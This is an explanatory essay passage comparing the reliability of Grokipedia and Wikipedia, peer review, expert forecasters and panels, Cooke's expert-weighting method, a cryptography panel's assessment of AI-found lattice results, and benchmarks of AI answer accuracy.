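*How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025) compared 17,790 pairs of articles on topics from Wikipedia's most-edited pages. Grokipedia's versions were much longer and had fewer references per word. According to Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026), some stayed close to Wikipedia, while 66% were rewritten more extensively. Grokipedia as a whole relied on left-leaning news outlets about as much as Wikipedia did, but the rewritten articles cited outlets further to the right, mainly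 in religion, history, literature and art.

Eibl and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a smaller study of six divisive American issues. *To wiki, perchance to groki* (Bayer and Mitchsavl, 2026) reports that the study found both encyclopedias generally left of centre, with Grokipedia modestly to the right of Wikipedia. Political lean does not show which encyclopedia is more accurate, since a true article can cite a partisan newspaper and a false one can cite outlets from both sides.

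### What the two encyclopedias cite

Triedman and Mantzarlis compared citations across nearly all of Grokipedia's launch version, using a list in which Wikipedia's editors classify frequently debated sources from "generally reliable" to "blacklisted". Mehdizadeh and colleagues studied 1,000 of the most-revised topics in September 2026. They had an AI model sort the two encyclopedias' nearly 600,000 citations on these topics by type of source.

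| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources (Triedman and Mantzarlis) | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing at least one "blacklisted" source (Triedman and Mantzarlis) | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Citations to academic work (Mehdizadeh and colleagues) | about 27% | about 10% |
| Citations to news reports (Mehdizadeh and colleagues) | 43.5% | 30.9% |
| Citations per 1,000 words (Mehdizadeh and colleagues) | 34.0 | 21.8 |

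A separate set of ratings based on several outside assessments gave much the same results as the list drawn up by Wikipedia's editors, which may seem an unfair standard for judging Grokipedia. Triedman works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, part of the organisation behind Wikipedia, but the study was independent of it. The share of articles with at least one blacklisted source was about nine times as high in Grokipedia as in Wikipedia. Grokipedia's greater length doesn't explain this difference, because citing about twice as many sources in total might only roughly double the share. Neither set of ratings covers most of the sources that the two encyclopedias cite.

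Grokipedia's launch version included 42 citations to the neo-Nazi site Stormfront. It also cited Grok's own conversations with users 1,050 times. In one of these, a user had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt. Grok described some of what it supplied as solid and some as speculative, and a claim from its answer ended up in Verhofstadt's entry. Mehdizadeh and colleagues found that by September 2026, 29 of their 1,000 articles cited Grokipedia itself, 269 times in all, so readers who follow those citations are led back to the same source.

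The two studies seem to disagree about academic sources. Triedman and Mantzarlis found more academic websites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited sites than among Wikipedia's, while Mehdizadeh and colleagues found that academic work made up a much smaller share of Grokipedia's citations. Differences in samples and methods may each explain part of this. About 10% of Wikipedia's citations in the later study linked to books on Google Books or the Internet Archive. Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified these links by the type of book, often as academic, whereas in a count of websites they are links to a general portal.

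The classification of citations is imperfect. A second AI model agreed with the first on 82% of a sample of 400 citations. On a subset where the models disagreed, two human coders agreed with each other only 30% of the time. This matters more for distinguishing news from opinion than for the wide gap in academic sources.

But Mehdizadeh and colleagues stress that source types don't measure accuracy. A government census is a better source for a town's population than a journal article that mentions it in passing. A genuine citation can also fail to support the sentence it follows. Grokipedia's lower share of academic sources does show that its claims rest less often on work that has been through scholarly review.

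### Errors and corrections

None of these large studies measured how many of Grokipedia's statements are true. The most direct comparison is a single case. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026), Bill Adair, a journalism professor and the founder of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, checked both encyclopedias' articles about himself. He found no errors in Wikipedia's and 32 in Grokipedia's, which was labeled as fact-checked by Grok. A second Grokipedia article merged him with a baseball player of the same name.

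Grokipedia's article was 5,600 words long and Wikipedia's was 700, so Grokipedia's had more opportunity for errors. But at Grokipedia's error rate, 700 words would contain about four errors, and the chance of finding none would be about 2% if errors occurred independently. Length alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference in errors. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia who became one of its best-known critics, also complained of invented details in his own Grokipedia entry.

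Two people's biographies are too few to establish an error rate for millions of articles. Adair also praised Grokipedia for finding details in obscure parts of the internet, whereas Wikipedia's article dwelt on trivial events in his career and contained no criticism of his work. The drug studies found the same weakness in Wikipedia, which was mostly accurate but left too much out.

Both encyclopedias make errors, so it matters how people can get them corrected. At first, Grokipedia decided on proposed edits in a median of about three minutes. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, examined 225,496 proposed edits and found that before April 24, 2026, the system had accepted 76.5% of those meant as factual corrections. After that date it made no decisions for more than three months. The SpaceX article did not mention that the company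 had gone public in June, although several readers had pointed this out. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting for a decision, and xAI had not announced any change.

The public log was unreliable too. A mass rewrite in March seems to have removed many of the passages that suggestions referred to, and the site then relabelled accepted suggestions as rejected. Nine of ten early corrections to one actress's entry now appeared as rejected, though the article seemed to include them. Wikipedia readers can compare two versions of a page to see what changed, but a Grokipedia reader who relied on this log would have wrongly concluded that those corrections had been rejected.

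Grokipedia is also a hard case for Goodwin's argument from visible effort. It too had devoted volunteers, 13 of whom had submitted nearly 40,000 suggested edits. Their devotion gave readers little assurance, because they could not publish a correction or restart the review when it stopped. The Wikipedia volunteers whose effort reassures Goodwin can change the text themselves.

In late September, Grok resumed checking some articles and processing readers' suggestions, according to CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026). Adair notes that Grokipedia shows these suggestions and whether Grok approved them, but still provides less information than Wikipedia does about its editors and their changes.

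Grokipedia may have helped Wikipedia. The economists Tin Cheuk Leung and Koleman Strumpf studied 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies, of which about 170,000 had a Grokipedia counterpart at launch. They paired these with similar biographies that had none and compared how much views and edits changed in each group after the launch. As Bayer and Mitchsavl report, pages with a counterpart gained views and human edits, and editing increased more where the two encyclopedias' texts differed more. Editors may have found facts or criticisms in Grokipedia that they could use to improve Wikipedia, and launch publicity may also have drawn people to these pages. The study covered only the first three weeks, so it can't show whether the extra editing lasted.

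## Peer review and expert panels under measurement

Mehdizadeh and colleagues' count of academic citations in Wikipedia and Grokipedia matters only if scholarly review makes a claim more trustworthy. In peer review, an editor or conference chair sends a manuscript to other specialists and uses their judgments to decide whether to publish it. Longino and Oreskes argue that much of science's authority rests on this kind of collective vetting. Researchers have spent decades measuring how well peer review performs, and they have also measured the performance of some expert panels.

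### Two committees for the same paper

NeurIPS, a leading conference on machine learning, has twice duplicated part of its review process. In 2014 its chairs sent a random tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that the committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

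The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on 882 papers, with similar results. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed about 203 papers, or 23%. If both had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed about 35%. On average, each committee rejected 50.6% of the papers the other accepted, compared with about 77% under random selection. The 23% figure includes 118 papers counted as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the disagreement rate is about 27%.

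The committees did worst at picking out the very best work. One chose 29 papers for special presentation and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

The chairs then showed the senior reviewers the other committee's discussion of papers on which the two had split. In 48% of the responses, the reviewer said the paper was borderline. In another 45% the reviewer stood by the original decision, and in only 7% did the reviewer think the other committee had been right. Some of the splits were more worrying than a difference in taste, because only one committee had noticed an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work.

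### Agreement and accuracy

These experiments measure agreement between committees, which is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. If each paper had one correct verdict, one committee would have been wrong in each of the 203 splits, making at least 11.5% of the 1,764 decisions wrong. The experiment sets no upper limit on the error rate, because both committees may have been wrong about papers on which they agreed. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that agree perfectly but choose badly because both select papers by the number of references.

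It's also doubtful that every paper has a single correct verdict, because reviewers judge novelty and importance as well as rigour. After correcting for some reviewers' harsher marking, Cortes and Lawrence found that about half of the variation in scores came from individual reviewers' subjective opinions. They also checked citations to the 2014 submissions seven years later. Review scores had no significant relation to citations among accepted papers, but rejected papers with lower scores tended to be cited less. They conclude that the process was good at identifying poor papers but not good ones. Citations measure influence, though, and a paper can be influential even if its findings are false.

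Journal reviewers agree with each other no more than NeurIPS reviewers do. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. Only about a third of the variation in ratings reflected agreement between reviewers. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when reviewers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree, averaged 0.17. Two reviewers who each recommend accepting half of the manuscripts would agree on 50% of them by chance, and on only about 58% with a kappa of 0.17.

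Kappa can be misleading when most verdicts are the same. If two reviewers each accept 90% of manuscripts and agree on 84%, their kappa is only 0.11, because chance alone would produce 82% agreement. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* uses similar reasoning to argue that peer review has a reputation for being unreliable partly because of how kappa measures agreement. Measured with a different version of kappa, reviewers at one German medical journal agreed substantially on what to accept but not on what to reject.

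The questions reviewers disagree about matter more than the overall figure. *Structured peer review*, a pilot at 23 Elsevier journals, asked reviewers of 107 manuscripts the same set of questions. They agreed most often, 72% of the time, about whether the text was well organised. They agreed only 53% of the time about whether the data supported the conclusions and 52% about whether the statistics were sound, the two questions that bear most directly on whether a paper is right.

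Disagreement among reviewers has no obvious fix. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews of grant applications in Norway and found that most of the factors it studied, such as reviewers' experience and expertise, had only small effects on agreement.

### Planted errors

Researchers can measure reviewers' accuracy directly by inserting errors into a paper and counting how many each reviewer finds. Sara Schroter and colleagues did this in 2008 with reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, 607 reviewers agreed to take part, and the researchers inserted nine major errors into each of three published reports of clinical trials. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine. *Keep calm and carry on* gives averages between 2.58 and 3.0 for the three papers.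 In 1998, Fiona Godlee and colleagues inserted eight errors into one paper, and no reviewer found more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*.

A rate of 2.6 in nine is about 29%, but journals rarely rely on one reviewer. If three reviewers each noticed a random 29% of the errors, together they would find about 64%. Real reviewers probably notice many of the same errors, since some are easier to see, so three of them would likely find between 29% and 64%.

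Training peer reviewers doesn't seem to help much. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four randomised trials with 616 reviewers and found that workshops, mentoring and feedback had no effect on the quality of their reports, although the estimate was imprecise.

### How often published findings hold up

If reviewers miss most errors, many published findings should fail to replicate. The largest recent test comes from SCORE, a project funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, repeated tests of 274 positive claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. They got a statistically significant result in the same direction for 55% of the claims, or for 49% of the papers if each paper counts once. The median effect, measured as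 a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

A failed replication doesn't prove the original claim false, since the replication itself may be wrong. The success rate also depends on the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 definitions and got rates from 29% to 75%. van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, found that one original study and one replication often contain too little information for a firm conclusion. When they pooled the two studies in each pair, they still found evidence of an effect in 59% to 81% of the pairs, depending on the method.

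Even a precise replication rate wouldn't show what peer review contributes, because SCORE tried to replicate only published work. If half of the claims in published papers replicate but only a fifth of those in rejected papers would, review is a useful filter. It isn't filtering for truth if claims in rejected papers would replicate just as often.

The New York Times (2026) reports that experts who predicted the outcomes of 132 of SCORE's replications were right about three-quarters of the time. All of those papers had passed peer review, and only about half of SCORE's papers replicated, so an expert's opinion of a paper adds information beyond the fact that it was published. The project had also hoped to train AI systems to make such predictions, but Brian Nosek, one of its leaders, said they would have to become much more accurate before anyone could use them on their own.

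### Improving papers and criticising them later

One purpose of peer review is to improve papers before publication, and its defenders can say it was never meant to certify truth. In a 1994 study at the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Steven Goodman and colleagues compared 111 manuscripts before and after review and editing. The later versions scored higher on 33 of 34 measures of quality, with some of the biggest gains in how honestly authors discussed the limits of their results. The study had no control group and can't separate the reviewers' work from the editors', but it suggests that readers of a reviewed paper will at least find it easier to see what the paper fails to show.

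The other defence is that science gets its reliability from criticism after publication. In 2004 the Cochrane Collaboration, which summarises medical evidence, published a review of computer programs that help patients manage their illnesses. Cochrane let anyone submit comments. *A Case Study of a Retracted Systematic Review* recounts how one scientist wrote in to say that the numbers looked reversed in 8 of the 11 studies, and explained why for each. Cochrane retracted the review. The error had reversed the findings, and the reviewers missed it before publication, but an outsider who could compare the review with its sources found it.

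SCORE shows how much this kind of criticism depends on openness. The New York Times reports that when the project's researchers had the original data and code for 143 papers, they got completely different results only about 9% of the time and roughly similar ones another 14%. When they had to write the code themselves, they got exactly the same results less than half the time. Mismatches are harder to interpret without the original code, because either side may have made the mistake and a critic can't check the original for errors.

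But nobody has to criticize a paper after it is published, and criticism can take a long time to arrive. Archaeologists discovered a hunting camp at Monte Verde in Chile in 1976 and dated it to about 14,500 years ago. Almost 50 years passed before an independent team repeated the work. In March 2026, that team dated the site to between 4,200 and 8,200 years ago, which the original researchers dispute. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recently failed to reproduce the results of an AI paper, and a journal rejected her report for lack of novelty.

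If papers are tested mainly by criticism after publication, review before publication may be unnecessary. The philosophers Remco Heesen and Liam Kofi Bright (2021) argue for abolishing it in *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?* Scientists would post papers in public archives when they thought them ready, and review would happen afterwards. Results would reach other researchers sooner, and nobody would spend months submitting a sound paper to one journal after another. Heesen and Bright examine the likely effects and conclude that, wherever present evidence allows a confident judgement, abolishing prepublication review would either help or make no difference.

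The planted-error studies support the case for abolishing prepublication review, since reviewers who miss so many serious errors can't be keeping out much flawed work. Still, editors guarantee at least two or three critical readers for most submissions they send out, and without that guarantee an unknown author's paper might get none. Abolition would also hurt Goldman's layperson more than specialists, because the layperson can't judge a paper without a credential. SCORE suggests that this credential is already weak in the social sciences.

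### AI reviewers at conferences

AI conferences receive so many papers that they have begun to use AI systems to help review them. In autumn 2025 AAAI, a large AI conference, added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system wrote all the AI reviews in less than a day, for under a dollar each. The AI reviews gave no scores and replaced no human reviewer.

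In a survey with 5,834 responses, participants rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, including spotting technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews had more nitpicking and were somewhat more likely to contain errors. Among committee members, 47% said the AI review had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% said it had missed points a person would probably have caught.

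These ratings are opinions about accuracy, and resentment may have biased some of them. An author may resent a human reviewer who recommended rejection, whereas the AI made no recommendations. Authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. Consistent with this possible bias, committee members favoured the AI reviews less strongly than authors did.

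Biswas and colleagues also ran a planted-error test. They had a language model insert one flaw into each of 783 versions of published papers, and their system found 64% of the flaws. A model given a single simple prompt found 43%. The 64% isn't directly comparable with the 29% that the *British Medical Journal*'s reviewers found, because the papers came from a different field, a model planted the errors, and another model decided whether the review had found them. A direct comparison would need people and AI systems to look for the same errors, and no human reviewers took this test.

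Other evaluations score AI reviewers against human decisions. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) compares an automated reviewer's verdicts with a conference's, using balanced accuracy, which is the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers. The reviewer scored 69% on papers from before its model's training data ended and 66% on later ones. Human reviewers scored 66% in the same study's analysis of the 2021 NeurIPS data. So the automated reviewer predicts a committee's verdict about as well as another committee does. That is a modest achievement, because committees overturn half of each other's acceptances, and it doesn't show whether any of these verdicts are right.

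Human reviewers' judgements correlate only weakly with one another, which weakens a common criticism of using language models as reviewers. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) objects that the models' judgements correlate only weakly with those of human reviewers. The paper also complains that undocumented choices in setting up a model can change how well it seems to perform. This objection is harder to answer, because conferences could report a good score for a system that behaves differently in use.

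Two conferences have run randomised trials of a more limited role for AI. At ICLR 2025, an AI system sent reviewers private comments on more than 20,000 of their reviews (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025). About 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews, which became longer and which blinded judges found more informative. ICML 2026 randomly assigned reviewers to a conservative or a permissive policy on using language models. According to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), 940 papers received reviews from both groups, so the researchers can compare reviews of the same paper. This design can isolate the policy's effect on what reviewers write, but deciding which reviews are more accurate would still require an independent check, such as planted errors.

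### Political forecasters

Forecasts are easier to score than reviews because the outcomes eventually become known. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). A typical question offered three possible futures, such as a country's growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same, and the experts gave a probability for each.

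On average, the experts' forecasts were little better than giving every outcome the same probability, and they were less accurate than simple statistical rules that extended recent trends. About 15% of the things the experts called impossible happened, and about a quarter of the things they called certain didn't. Specialists in a region were hardly more accurate about it than well-read experts in other subjects. The forecasters the media consulted most tended to be less accurate.

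The result doesn't show that expertise is worthless. Tetlock chose questions whose answers informed people considered uncertain, so his findings reveal little about how well experts answer easier ones. Undergraduates who worked from short briefings did much worse than the experts. Knowledge helped up to the level of a careful newspaper reader, but further knowledge added little.

Forecasters' style of thinking did predict their accuracy. Tetlock borrowed Isaiah Berlin's contrast between hedgehogs, who explain everything by one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and doubt all of them, and found that foxes forecast better. So knowing how forecasters reach their opinions can be evidence of how reliable they are, but anyone who relied on titles or fame would have looked at the wrong part of the process. Tetlock needed thousands of scored forecasts to find out which part mattered.

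### Cooke's method for weighting experts

Many decisions can't wait for decades of forecasts. Engineers may need to know how long a new kind of valve will last, or volcanologists how likely an eruption is this month. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, devised a way to give a panel a short track record in an afternoon. He set out the method, now known as the classical model, in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991).

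The organisers ask each expert two sets of questions. The target questions are the ones they want answered. The seed questions come from the same field, and the organisers know the answers or soon will, but the experts don't. For every question, an expert gives three numbers, which the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These numbers divide the possible values into four bands, which should contain the true value 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

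Suppose three engineers, Ada, Ben and Carla, have to estimate the life of a new pump. As seed questions, the organisers ask about 20 old pumps for which they have service records. For simplicity, each engineer gives the same three numbers for every old pump. All three choose 60 months as the middle number but differ in how sure they are. Ada's low and high numbers are 40 and 80 months, Ben's are 55 and 65, and Carla's are 10 and 110.

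The calibration score comes first. With 20 seed questions, a perfectly calibrated expert expects 1, 9, 9 and 1 true values in the four bands. For Ada the actual counts are 1, 9, 8 and 2. Cooke measures the gap between actual counts n and expected counts e by

D = 2 × Σ n ln(n/e),

where the sum runs over the four bands and an empty band adds nothing. For Ada, D is 2 × (8 ln(8/9) + 2 ln 2), or about 0.89. Her calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a gap at least this large by luck. Statisticians find it from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, and here it's 0.83. Eight of the 20 pumps fell outside Ben's narrow range, when he should have expected two. His D is 12.4 and his score is 0.006.

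The information score rewards narrow ranges. The organisers take the lowest and highest numbers that anybody gave, 10 and 110, and widen that span by a tenth at each end, to run from 0 to 120 months. They then compare each expert with someone who knows nothing and spreads the probability evenly over the whole span. If p is the probability an expert gives to a band and r is the share of the span which that band covers, the score is

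Σ p ln(p/r).

Ada's outer bands each cover a third of the span and her inner bands each cover a sixth, so she scores 0.1 × ln(0.05/0.333) + 0.9 × ln(0.45/0.167), or about 0.70. Carla's range is so wide that she scores close to zero. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores.

| Engineer | Range in months | Pumps in the four bands | Calibration | Information | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
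| Ada | 40–80 | 1, 9, 8, 2 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Ben | 55–65 | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 1.92 | 0.012 |
| Carla | 10–110 | 0, 10, 10, 0 | 0.24 | 0.018 | 0.004 |

Ben's information score is nearly three times Ada's, but his calibration score is well over a hundred times lower, so he gains nothing by sounding sure. Organisers often also set a minimum calibration score. With a minimum of 0.05, Ben is excluded and Ada gets more than 99% of the remaining weight.

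Finally, the organisers average the experts' probabilities for the target question using these weights. If the engineers give the same numbers for the new pump as for the old ones, the panel's 90% range is about 38 to 82 months. If the organisers had weighted all three equally, the range would have been about 17 to 103 months, which is accurate enough but too wide to be much use in planning a maintenance budget.

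Ada may have been lucky with those 20 pumps. To check whether the weights carry over to new questions, researchers use cross-validation, computing the weights from some of the seed questions and testing them on the rest. Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke (2017) did this for 33 studies in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. They set the weights using 80% of the seed questions, then scored the resulting combinations on the other 20% by multiplying the calibration score by the information score. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result that lopsided would occur about once in a thousand times.

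On the held-out questions, the performance-weighted panels were less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones, scoring about 75% as high on calibration. They scored higher overall because their answers were about twice as informative. Cooke chose to multiply the two scores, and a user who fears overconfidence more than vagueness could reasonably prefer equal weights.

The method also has the houseboat tenant's problem. Ada's record with old pumps is good evidence about the new one only if the new one fails for similar reasons. Seed questions can't establish that, so someone who understands pumps has to.

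### Panels that rest on their procedure

Panels that write clinical guidelines seldom score their members. A guideline tells doctors, for example, whom to screen for a disease or which drug to try first, and its authority comes largely from how the panel worked. *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (US Institute of Medicine, 2011) set standards that many panels now follow in some form. Members with conflicts of interest should be a minority, and the chair should have none. The panel should base its advice on a systematic review of the research, say how strong the evidence is for each recommendation, publish a draft for comment and update the guideline when new studies appear.

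The widely used GRADE system sorts evidence into high, moderate, low and very low certainty. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies usually start at low. Panels then mark the evidence down for problems such as biased methods, conflicting results or too few patients. A doctor who reads "strong recommendation, low certainty" knows that the panel firmly backs the advice but could be wrong about the facts.

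These rules give guidelines most of what source B offers, since outsiders can see the evidence, identify the panel members and object to the draft. It is harder to say whether the rules also make the advice more accurate, because there is no list of correct recommendations to compare a guideline with. Instruments for rating guidelines mostly measure whether the panel followed and reported the right steps, so a high rating can't show whether the advice is accurate.

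The best indirect evidence concerns how panels grade the support for their recommendations. In a 2014 *JAMA* article, Mark Neuman and colleagues followed 619 of the firmest recommendations of two American heart associations into the next edition of each guideline. The later panels kept 80% of them, including about 90% of those based on several randomised trials, 81% of those based on one trial or on observational studies, and 74% of those based on expert opinion. These grades therefore help predict which advice will last. But survival only shows that a panel agreed with its predecessor, and the two may share members and assumptions. Agreement between two NeurIPS committees has the same weakness.

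The evidence for conflict-of-interest rules is thinner. Camilla Nejstgaard and colleagues (2020) reviewed the research for the *BMJ* and found that guidelines whose authors had financial ties to a company were about 1.26 times as likely to favour its product, but the data were compatible with anything from a slight reduction to a 69% increase. Favouring a product also isn't always a mistake, since some products work. Nobody seems to have tested whether public comment makes recommendations more accurate, by giving some panels a comment period and others none. Public comment may still be worth having for the sake of the patients who must live with the advice, but that reason belongs to the independent claim and doesn't depend on accuracy.

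### The cryptographers' panel

In November 2026 a panel of experts had to assess work that an AI system had produced and a computer had already checked. The work concerned lattice cryptography, which hides secrets in high-dimensional grids that are easy to navigate with a key and very hard to navigate without one. Lattice cryptography underlies ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards meant to protect data from future quantum computers. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that on November 30 Anthropic published results found by unreleased Claude models. The most prominent was a new quantum attack on some of the mathematical problems behind those standards. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the proofs had passed machine checking in Lean.

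A checked proof establishes how the attack's running time grows as the problem gets larger, but that alone doesn't tell people who run banks or hospitals whether their data is safe. The running time is roughly n raised to the power c × log n, where n describes the size of each structured piece of the lattice and c depends on how many pieces there are. In the standards, n is 256, so log n is 8 in base 2. A statement about growth leaves c open, yet its value can determine whether the attack is practical. As an illustration, if c were 1, the attack would need about 2⁶⁴ steps, which large projects have managed on ordinary computers. If c were 16, it would need 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, which nobody will ever manage.

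The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 experts, supplied the missing estimate. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) says that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest versions of the two standards, even on assumptions that favour the attacker, and calls this scale "galactic". Older attacks need far fewer operations and are still far from feasible. The panel also explained that the theorem has less bearing on the standards than it might seem to, because the new attack gains its advantage as n grows, whereas the standards keep n at 256 and get stronger by adding more pieces.

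The panel also advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards, because quantum computers could break the systems now in use with far fewer resources than this attack needs. It recommended using the highest security level each application can support and combining schemes that rest on different mathematics. It urged standards bodies to approve more alternatives, even if they are somewhat less efficient. A proof could not have produced this advice, which required weighing one risk against another and both against expense.

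The panel has no track record as a body, so readers have to go by its members' standing and its published reasons. Keegan Ryan, of the security firm Trail of Bits, also concluded in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography. His article came out a day after the panel's statement, so it may not be a fully independent opinion. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) reports a similar view from Anthropic itself, though the company added that the results lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices. Other cryptographers can redo the estimate of the attack's computing requirements. The panel also made at least one testable forecast, that somebody will improve the attack in the near future.

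Anthropic also said that its models had found no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on systems that use unstructured lattices. Lean can't check this, because failing to find an attack isn't a theorem. The finding is only as reassuring as the search was thorough, and outsiders can learn how thorough it was only from the people who ran the models. The panel asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems they couldn't break and how much effort they put into each.

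## How the accuracy of AI answers is measured

Very few AI answers are reviewed by a large group of experts. People judge the accuracy of the rest mostly from tests, which require someone to supply the right answers. How well and how soon someone can do that depends on the kind of question.

### Short factual questions

The simplest tests use short questions with one right answer, such as the year a bridge opened. The question writers supply the correct answers in advance, so testers can score a new model on the day it comes out.

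Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test covering business, health, law, science, software and the humanities. Its accuracy figure is the share of all questions that a model gets right. Its hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that the model answers wrongly, rather than declining or answering in part. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer doesn't lower it.

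At about the start of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, at 54 to Fable's 46, and a hallucination rate of only 11%. These figures are enough to work out roughly what each model did with every 100 questions (the second row adds up to 101 because of rounding):

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Share of full answers that were right |
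|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 93% |

Fable gives 9 more right answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones, so it serves a user better only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about half the benefit of a right one.

A model can also score higher on this test while guessing more. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than its predecessor, but that its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when uncertain.

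Hallucination rates are only rough evidence of calibration. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, but a model that declined every question would score 0%. Argon's net score was not among the top three, so it can't have got more than about half of the questions right. A full test of calibration would require the model to state its confidence in each answer, because answering or declining shows only whether its confidence passed some threshold.

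Testers can change how readily a model declines to answer by adding a few sentences to the prompt. *SimpleQA Verified*, from the research institute Epoch AI, describes a set of 1,000 factual questions that Google built from an earlier OpenAI test. When Epoch asked the questions without added instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026, Epoch began telling models that the test was a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers. Across the models it tested again, the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1%. The new scores are a better measure of what models know, but they no longer measure how often a user who simply asks a question will get a wrong answer.

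### Answers that experts have to grade

A good answer to a patient who describes chest pain and asks what to do can be worded in many ways, so testers ask experts to write a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain, before any model answers. OpenAI's HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Artificial Analysis also works with the company Harvey to run a legal test of 120 private tasks from 24 areas of practice.

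These tests use professional opinion as the ground truth, and averaging scores over a rubric can hide a serious failure. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted items, and one of them is telling the patient to call an ambulance. An answer that omits only that item scores 90%. Rubrics can also miss errors that their writers didn't foresee. A lawyer can't list every court case that a model might invent, so the legal test now gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if the work satisfies every item. Neither test measures how patients or clients fared, so both are open to the complaint that Hatherley and colleagues made about diagnostic accuracy.

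### The broadcasters' audit

The right answer to a question about the news may change within days, and auditors usually rely on journalists to supply it. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports one of the largest audits, by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Between May 24 and June 10, 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from audience searches, such as who the Pope is and how Donald Trump calculated his tariffs. A total of 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

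Raters judged each answer on its accuracy, its sourcing, and whether it separated opinion from fact, added opinions of its own, and gave enough context. They counted an inaccuracy as "significant" if it could materially mislead the reader, and defined significant problems on the other criteria similarly. Overall, 45% of answers had at least one significant problem, and 81% had at least one problem of any size.

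The headline figure mixes very different faults. The EBU also published its raw counts, from which the last column here follows:

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem | Significant factual inaccuracy (apart from misquotation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

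Gemini did far worse than the others overall because its sources were often missing or wrong, but it had the lowest rate of significant factual inaccuracies. Someone who cares only about whether answers are true would be misled by its overall figure of 76%. A defender of process legitimacy could reply that missing sources are a serious fault in themselves, because without them readers can't check the rest of the answer.

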